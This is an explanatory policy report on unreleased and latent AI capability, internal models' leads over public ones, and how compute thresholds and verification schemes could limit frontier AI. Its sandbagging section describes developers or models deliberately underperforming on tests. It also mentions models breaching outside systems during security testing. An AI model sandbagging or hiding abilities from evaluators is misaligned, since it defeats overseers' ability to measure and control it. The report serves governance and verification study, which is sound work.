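# Unreleased and latent AI capability in compute limits and evaluation agreements

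## Unreleased and latent capability, and what AI agreements can limit

Latent capability is whatever an AI developer's models can do, or could do soon with further work, that people outside the company have not observed. Developers' unreleased models, meaning trained models that neither customers nor the public can use, are the clearest case. Released models can have latent capability too, because any model may be able to do more than its tests have shown.

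The subject became a pressing policy issue in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days with a list of possible limits in *How to pace the US frontier*. Others have since proposed company pledges, national laws and treaties. All of these proposals require someone to know what capabilities the developers have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders cannot currently see what happens inside them.

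### How a model gets its abilities

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a simplified account of how AI models are developed. A company builds a large computer, uses it to train a model on a huge, unsorted body of data, and then applies other techniques to bring out what the model has learned.

The long first stage is pretraining. The model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares that guess with the token that really comes next, and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes a little more likely. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model still predicts text that it has not seen. Over N tokens it is

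loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

so a perfect predictor would score 0, and lower is better. Another name for the same quantity is log-perplexity. On OpenAI's own test text it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the base of the original ChatGPT, to about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026. Nobody could have read the mathematics off the number beforehand. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

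In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists some of what Anthropic's models learn at this stage: solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless. None of this affects pretraining loss, which describes only the base model.

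A model can become more capable even after all training has ended. Better prompts, tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and more computing time can each improve what it achieves with the same weights. Much of the extra computing time goes into chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This reasoning does not change the model's loss, but OpenAI's chief scientist judges that it drastically increases what a model can do.

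A developer does not have to release a model at any of these points. It can extend a pretraining run, put an old base model through a new round of reinforcement learning, or connect it to better tools without outsiders seeing it. The gains can be large. Kaplan compared three Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, and a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) interprets OpenAI's loss chart similarly. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, and that pretraining has improved quickly again only since then.

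### Four kinds of latent capability

A company can finish a model without releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They argue that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and that some may never be deployed any other way. OpenAI's loss chart includes one such internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) redrew the chart for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and they marked this model with a hollow square and left it out of their trend line. It is hard to measure how far such models are ahead of public ones.

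*Unelicited ability.* Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time to bring out what a model can do. It usually lags behind the model's ability. For example, when GPT-4 was released in 2023, it could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI noticed this and began training models to do it, which produced the reasoning models of the following years.

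Sandbagging means performing below one's ability in a test, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, in which a company trains a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Whenever the test text contains a Z, the model gives the correct token a probability of zero. Because the loss is calculated from the logarithm of that probability, it becomes infinite, even though the model is very capable. An auditor would catch this, but might miss subtler versions, and reasonable people may disagree over whether a training choice counts as gaming the test. The paper suggests that auditors might need to do some training of their own to recover abilities that a company has deliberately obscured.

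An ability is *within reach* when no model has it yet but the developer has the chips, data and methods to build one that does soon. Suppose an agreement stops companies from training better models but not from looking for better training methods. The methods pile up unused, and a company that breaks the agreement, or outlasts it, can catch up very quickly. Such a stockpile is usually called an overhang, and Larsen and colleagues think almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. An overhang shortens a party's breakout time, which is the time it needs to go from compliance to a prohibited capability.

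One model can be an instance of several of these kinds, but they are worth distinguishing because they differ in who knows about the capability. A developer knows which models it has kept back and whether it has rigged a test, and it has a fair idea of what it could build next. But nobody knows about unelicited ability, and if a model sandbags on its own initiative, the developer may know no more about it than an inspector does.

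### What an agreement can limit

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, observe that any scheme that really slows development must either reduce an input, such as computing power or labour, or impose a safeguard that makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. The candidates for a limit can be judged by that standard.

An agreement can limit how many *chips* a party has or what it does with them. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and perhaps 25% for safety research whose code and outputs it publishes. Such a rule has to separate work that improves capabilities from work that does not. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) find no sharp line between the two. The simplest robust definition would count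 everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They propose a narrower one, but would still rather count harmless work as capabilities work than count capabilities work as harmless.

An AI agreement can limit *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It can limit *a measured property* of the model. For example, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a pretraining loss and not go below it until they have met a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Or it can set a ceiling on *test results*, such as a capability index or an assessor's estimate of risk.

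Limits on *internal use* are a newer idea. Lifland and colleagues favour letting a company use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after the model finishes training. According to IT之家, Kaplan also wants a delay before a frontier model is used to help build its successor. Finally, an agreement can limit *release*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes release delays from pacing, because a company that holds a model back for longer testing keeps improving its models at the same speed. Such delays may protect the public from a dangerous product, but they add to the stock of unreleased models.

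The table shows which of these limits would constrain each of the four kinds of latent capability. "Yes" means the limit would do so in principle, assuming a party declares every chip, training run and model it has.

| Limit on | Unreleased models | Unelicited ability | Sandbagged ability | Ability within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New models only | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Training compute | New models only | Partly | Partly | No |
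| A measured property, such as loss | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Test results | Yes | Only what testers bring out | Only what testers bring out | No |
| Internal use | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Release | No | No | No | No |

Several of the "partly" entries have the same cause. Sandbagging cannot lower a count of chips or operations, because the count does not depend on how a model behaves in a test. But the count limits only the scale of the effort, and it reveals little about what a model under the ceiling can do. Loss reflects whatever pretraining put into the base model, elicited or not, but omits what later training and tools add. For limits on internal use, the wording of the rule matters a good deal. A nine-month wait applies to every model whatever its score, so it also delays the use of hidden abilities. A ban on using models above some capability score depends on how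 accurately the test measures capability.

The last column has a single "yes". Limits on models don't restrict the means of making better models, and even a limit on chips weakens as improved methods get more capability from the same chips.

### Correct and complete declarations

Everything in the table depends on that assumption about declaring. A declaration is what a party reports about its chips, training runs, models or test results. It is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. For example, a developer might report three models, with accurate training compute figures and test scores for each. If it also has a fourth, stronger model, the report is correct but incomplete, and it is useless because it omits the developer's strongest model.

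Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build their whole scheme for checking AI rules on this distinction. They divide the work into four tasks:

- checking that a party really did the training or other computing that it declared;
- checking that the declared models, data and code obey the rules;
- checking that no large undeclared job ran on declared chips;
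- checking that no large undeclared collection of chips exists.

The first two checks concern what is in the declaration, and the other two concern whether it is complete. A party with something to hide will choose the check it is most likely to beat, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four, not their average. If three of the checks would each expose cheating nine times in ten, but the search for hidden chips would do so only three times in ten, the regime as a whole would catch cheating about three times in ten.

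The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection, where completeness has been harder to verify for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In a report on its inspection methods, the IAEA (2013) described a right and an obligation to verify correctness, to give assurance that nobody has diverted declared material, and completeness, to give assurance that no undeclared nuclear activity exists. A timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021) shows the emphasis shifting towards completeness. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspection agreements should serve to verify completeness as well as correctness.

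Legal authority did not make it easy to rule out undeclared nuclear material. By 2024, 137 states had accepted both a full inspection agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency could conclude for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed. This is not evidence that the 61 cheated, but it does show that ruling out undeclared material takes much longer than verifying declared material, even when governments cooperate and inspectors can weigh the substance.

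The difficulty is partly logical. An inspector can check correctness by testing a listed model or a logged training run, but checking completeness means showing that no stronger model exists anywhere, with no particular item to start from. Baker and colleagues propose accounting for computing power instead. Chips are physical, and large training runs need thousands of them for months, so if legitimate work explains all of the chip time, none is left for a large secret run. They chose to track chips rather than algorithms or stored data because algorithms and data take up so little space.

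In an example disclosure that Larsen and Dean drew up for an imaginary company, 7% of the computing power is idle. For a company with 100,000 chips, that would equal 7,000 chips running around the clock, which is already "large-scale" by Baker and colleagues' definition. So the inspector has to verify that the chips reported as idle really were idle. Baker and colleagues' methods may miss work below that scale entirely, and some elicitation needs very little computing power.

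Compute accounting also begins only when the agreement does. Later measurements of compute use will not reveal a stored model from before that day, though they might if it is run on a large scale. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. An article in the IAEA's bulletin lists the initial declaration of a state with a significant nuclear programme among the problems of checking that a state has declared everything, and says that none of these problems can be handled well without a high level of cooperation from the state. AI developers have so far set the terms of their own cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually deep access, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

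Unelicited ability is even harder to declare. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear once log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A developer in that position could list every model it owns in good faith and still be unable to declare what they can do.

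## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

Unreleased models are the easiest kind of latent capability to measure, because the developer can test them and sometimes publishes the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both published results in late 2026. By Anthropic's figures, its best internal model that November was two to five months ahead of the best model its customers could use, depending on how one converts scores into time. OpenAI published less, and the lead of its internal models over its public ones is hard to express in months.

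### Unreleased models on the companies' own charts

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan replied to OpenAI's loss chart by publishing one for Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the values, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Three of the points are internal models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released. The table compares them with public Claude models from the same months. A better model has a lower loss and a higher index score.

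| Claude model | Month in 2026 | Available to the public? | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Yes | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Yes | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | No | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | No | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | Yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | No | 0.225 | 186.3 |

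The best internal model was 1.2 index points ahead of the best public one in August, 4.4 ahead in September and 6.9 ahead in November. Three comparisons are weak evidence of a trend, and the first gap would have been 5.9 points if Fable 5.1 had come out a few weeks later. But the internal models improved by 10.5 points over those months, compared with 4.8 for the public ones. An earlier gain of 10.5 points took Anthropic eight months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

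Anthropic's internal model in September already scored higher than Fable 5.2 did in November. By this index, customers who bought Fable 5.2 got roughly what Anthropic's staff had two months earlier. Public Claude models gained about 1.9 points a month between June and November. At that pace, they would need a little over three and a half months to close the 6.9-point gap with the November internal model. The same calculation using loss gives nearly five months. These estimates are rough, because a point on the index doesn't have a fixed value and Anthropic could release its next model sooner.

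Leaving out internal models also distorts estimates of how fast AI is improving. Public models alone don't rule out that Anthropic made a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace, but the internal models do, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). Including the newest of the internal models raised the estimated growth of Anthropic's index from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate, the figure in METR's November assessment.

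The unreleased model on OpenAI's chart, from November 22, has a loss of 0.732, while GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest public model, is at 0.761. The difference of 0.029 is about as large as the one between GPT-4o and the bigger GPT-4.5, but it may mean a larger gain in ability today. In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as loss approaches its unknown minimum. The unreleased model is also nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra to 0.70, where he expects further transformative abilities. Anthropic's loss numbers are much lower, but that does not mean its models are better, because each company measures loss on its own text. Anthropic also had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model to compare with its own, so the two companies' internal leads can't be compared.

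### Claude Mythos Preview

The charts give dates only to the month, but Anthropic published the day its staff could first use Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model with exceptional hacking ability.

During training, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would have very strong general capabilities. It was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening a model to widespread internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Staff got an early version on February 24. On April 7, Anthropic published a system card, which describes the model and its test results, and gave a small number of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work only.

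The public got a comparable model on June 9, when Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. According to the models' joint system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners.

The restricted release came 42 days after first internal use, and it took 105 days from first internal use until anyone could use a model of the same class. Putting Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in the same class seems fair because they have the same pretraining loss. For hacking ability, though, the lag has not ended, because Fable 5 blocks the tasks that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

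For the first 42 days, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. A few outsiders knew, because Anthropic had given the model to external testers, including government organisations. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's latest risk report, which covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6.

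In October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, quotes the remark. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record of restraint, and the company may well have lost customers because of the delay. But Anthropic's own staff used the model from February onwards, and that use matters more for an agreement on pacing.

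### Model 2, and why companies keep models inside

By the summer, Anthropic had a model that it did not intend to release. It disclosed the model as "Model 2" in an August 2026 risk report covering the period up to July 15. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top model at the time. SiliconANGLE reported that staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks.

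Model 2's lead looks quite different on two measurements in the risk report. On AECI it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates in *Anthropic Risk Report* to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

The likely explanation is that Model 2 was built mainly for Anthropic's own research and engineering, so it improved on only some of the benchmarks in AECI. thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills that a public product would need, and that the index therefore understates the model. He presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes.

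That seems too strong. Anthropic calls Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview was. The research test may also be noisy, since Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below its predecessor on it. Even so, the mismatch is awkward for anyone who wants to limit AI by capping an index score. A main purpose of such a cap would be to slow AI that does AI research, and Model 2's lead on that skill looks larger than the index suggests.

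Model 2 may not be on Kaplan's charts. It existed by mid-July, and the earliest internal model on the charts is from August. The scores don't match either. If the 1.5 points are measured from Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, Model 2 would score about 171.4, well below the August model's 175.8. Anthropic may have since recalculated the index or retested the same model with better tools. If it did neither, it had at least five unreleased models in the second half of 2026: the three on the charts, Model 2, and a "Model 1" that the risk report describes as broadly similar to Mythos 5.

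Companies also kept models internal before 2026, but apparently for different reasons. In June 2024, Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation, later that year. It then removed the promise from its website and never released the model. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, compares two explanations. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model had performed well, and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data and grade outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bloomberg and The Information reported that the leading companies were disappointed with their large training runs.

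Both accounts could be true. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the earlier Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it could move most of a large model's ability into a cheaper one, it had little reason to sell the large one. Understanding AI argued that a company with a dramatically better model would sell it even at a very high price, so Claude 3.5 Opus was probably not that impressive. That inference was sensible in 2024, but it fails for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public because of what it could do. The lack of a release alone is therefore now poor evidence of how strong a model is.

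### Effects before release

An unreleased model can affect people who have no access to it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and SiliconANGLE reported that an unreleased model was responsible for one of the breaches. According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

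On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased mathematics model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

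Some OpenAI staff had expected this. Pachocki writes that the company had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. After the upgrade to the model with a loss of about 0.76, employees watched the answers arrive one by one in an internal chat thread. Pachocki gives no date for the upgrade, so outsiders cannot tell how long the company had known its model could do research mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has almost the same loss, so the public may have got a model with a similar base about a month after the manuscripts appeared. However, a similar loss does not guarantee similar mathematical ability.

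In cryptography the companies published even less. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that they had already told the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. Both are now moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that US agencies and a group of eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, have urged a rapid switch more widely.

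Models that nobody outside the companies could use have changed security plans across much of the technology industry. The companies say only that the discoveries came in recent months, and they are withholding the exact timelines and their methods. This is understandable, since details could help attackers. The gap between internal and public models was also useful here, because it gave defenders some warning. thezvi thinks that some future discoveries of this kind could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

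### The lags in months

Each lag in the table starts on the earliest date a model is known to have existed inside the company. Lags marked "so far" run to December 5, 2026.

| Case | Earliest known date inside | What outsiders got | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus (history) | By December 2024 | No release | No end |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Restricted access on April 7; a public model of its class on June 9 | 1.4 to partners, 3.5 to the public |
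| Model 2 | By July 15, 2026 | No release planned; Fable 5.1 apparently passed its AECI score in August | About 1 on AECI |
| Anthropic's August model | August 2026 | Opus 5.5 passed its AECI score in September; Fable 5.2 passed its loss in November | About 1 on AECI, about 3 on loss |
| Anthropic's September model | September 2026 | No public Claude model as good | More than 2 so far |
| Anthropic's November model | November 2026 | No public Claude model as good | Up to 1 so far |
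| OpenAI's mathematics model | By October 6, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with a similar loss, in November | About 1, probably more |
| OpenAI's November model | By November 22, 2026 | No public OpenAI model with as low a loss | At least 0.4 so far |
| Models behind the cryptography findings | "Recent months" | Findings only, without methods | Unknown |

Averaging these lags would be misleading because most of them haven't ended, and the lag for a model that a company never releases never will. Those that have ended lasted between about one month and three and a half months. Some of the short lags also depend on the measure. Opus 5.5 overtook Anthropic's August model on the index within about a month, but no public Claude model matched the August model's loss until November.

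The cases are also the ones that companies chose to disclose. A company may publish strong internal results to impress investors or support its case for regulation, and may keep quiet about a model that would help its rivals. Models released within days of being finished don't attract attention, which makes the typical lag look longer than it is. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Nearly all the evidence comes from two companies. Microsoft has published the loss of one base model, 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text, and thezvi has called on Google and the other frontier developers to publish theirs.

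Outsiders can't check the starting dates. Mythos Preview is the only case here with an exact day of first internal use, and that date comes from Anthropic. Tech Trenches raises the same problem about Anthropic's announcement that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. The blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A system card or a chart in a blog post offers weaker assurance than a prospectus.

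Companies can use far more computing time on a task than their customers do, an advantage that even a full list of models and dates would not show. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, puts the difference at about 10,000 times, though this is a rough impression, not a measurement. Kaplan's index scores have a milder version of the problem, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. With enough computing time, a company may get results that no customer has seen from a model already on sale, but the table's method would give that model a lag of zero.

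## Training compute limits and the capability they miss

Most AI laws that set a numerical limit, and several draft treaties, count the computation used to train a model instead of measuring what the model can do. A developer can estimate that number before the model exists, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. The weakness of counting computation is that its relationship to ability keeps changing, and developers know more about the change than regulators do.

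### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule may be a ban, a duty to report the training run, or a presumption that the model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

For each token of training text, the chips run the model forward to get its prediction and then backward to work out how each weight should change. The forward step takes about two operations per parameter (another word for a weight), one multiplication and one addition. The backward step takes about four. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore roughly

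C ≈ 6ND

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N counts only these "active" ones. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take C ≈ 6 × (2×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 4.8×10^25 FLOP. A rule that starts at 10^25 FLOP would apply to this model, but not one that starts at 10^26.

The company has to choose N and D before the run begins, so it can report the estimate in advance, which is the main reason for using compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that relies on compute thresholds. The researchers would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Under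 the draft, a party would hand over the training code, the data and a compute estimate before any sizeable run. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing.

Large runs are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft treaty uses. If a company gets 40% of that in practice, the imaginary run above would occupy about 14,000 H100s for 100 days. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, the chips alone would cost about $440 million. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes such a run as a reasonably visible industrial event that can leave evidence before anyone finishes or deploys the model. Early evidence matters because a finished model is easy to copy.

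The compute count also depends on definitions. Chips can do more operations per second if they use less precise numbers, so a developer could report different totals for similar work. The MIRI draft converts all operations to one standard precision, or uses the raw count if that is higher. It defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running a finished model (inference) does not count as training.

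### Thresholds in laws and draft treaties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The rule has applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. A company can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

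California's SB 53 uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and New York adopted the same figure in its RAISE Act. The figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden that is no longer in effect. By mid-2025 it had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Limits in draft treaties vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Their bans begin at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues set the lowest limit, 10^24, in the MIRI draft because they expected models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025 and wanted some margin in case methods improved. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, had used about 3×10^24 FLOP. They estimated that 50 to 100 existing models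 were already above the limit.

In its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic proposed obligations for companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also pass a test of financial size (Anthropic, 2026).

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties |
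| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25, for large companies only | Testing, publication and outside evaluation |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | Monitoring and prior approval |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | Ban |
| Three other draft treaties | 10^25 to 10^27 | Ban |

### The 10^26 disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan revealed in a reply to OpenAI that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were below the American threshold, and that many used far less than 10^26 FLOP, IT之家 reported. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the same day that some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier of AI capability. The compute count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026),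 a LessWrong post that links to McCandlish's clarification.

In March 2025, Willison (2025) published Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Those models may well have been bigger, but most of the ones released in 2026 still did not reach 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

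According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that a law relying on the 10^26 threshold alone could miss some quite capable models. McCandlish said this reliance had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although the efficiency claim is also good publicity and outsiders can't check it.

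"Most" leaves room for important exceptions. Anthropic sells small and medium-sized models as well as large ones, so the statement could be true even if its strongest models all used more than 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov says that Mythos and Fable likely used more than that, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov supposes, for illustration, that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that later improvements in pretraining are worth a factor of three. A new model as strong as Fable 5 would then still need about 10^26 FLOP. These are guesses, but they are consistent with what Anthropic has said.

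The disclosure covers only released models. Anthropic has published a loss and an index score for the internal model it had in November, but not its training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether a 10^26 rule would apply to the strongest system the company is known to have.

backslashN thinks the news is bad for most proposed treaties that depend on monitoring compute. One of them, known as Plan A, would make improvements in algorithms public, on the assumption that every computing cluster large enough to exploit them is under watch. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, a secret project needs fewer chips, and the agreement can't hold for as long.

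### How a fixed threshold loosens

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly training is becoming more efficient. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then modelled the relation to training compute F as

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k describes how much a model gains from more compute, and b describes the quality of the training methods and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models. These were chosen because models within a family share the same training methods and data and differ mainly in scale. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

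At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26/6^t FLOP after t years. The table compares this with two other rates. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. Ho and colleagues get twentyfold a year from the Llama 3.1 family alone, a result they are suspicious of but had no strong reason to exclude.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Months until the requirement falls tenfold |
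|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 25 |
| 6 times | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 |
| 20 times | 5.0×10^24 | 2.5×10^23 | 9 |

The estimates are uncertain, ranging across the three families from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which they did not have enough data to test. Still, the central estimate implies that cutting a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

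The loosening also makes runs less visible. With the same assumptions as before, 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the same capability would take about 800. Inspectors would probably notice the larger cluster, but the smaller one would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

Progress may come in sudden jumps that average rates don't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced compute needs about sevenfold. They worry that another invention of this size could arrive with little warning, so their draft bans research into better training methods as well as large runs, and limits monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. Without the research ban, even their strict limit would weaken quickly. After two years at the sixfold annual rate,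 a 10^24 cap would allow models as capable as those that needed 3.6×10^25 at the start.

A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. As large runs become routine, the threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while a company with unusually good methods can build a stronger model without reaching it.

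### Gains outside the count

If a rule counts each training run separately, a developer can stay under its compute threshold by splitting training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For example, if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a developer could use 9×10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 5×10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither run exceeds the threshold, but together they use 1.4×10^26 FLOP. A rule that adds the runs together would solve this problem, but it would still count an operation used to practise difficult programming tasks the same as one used to predict web pages, although the two can add very different amounts of ability.

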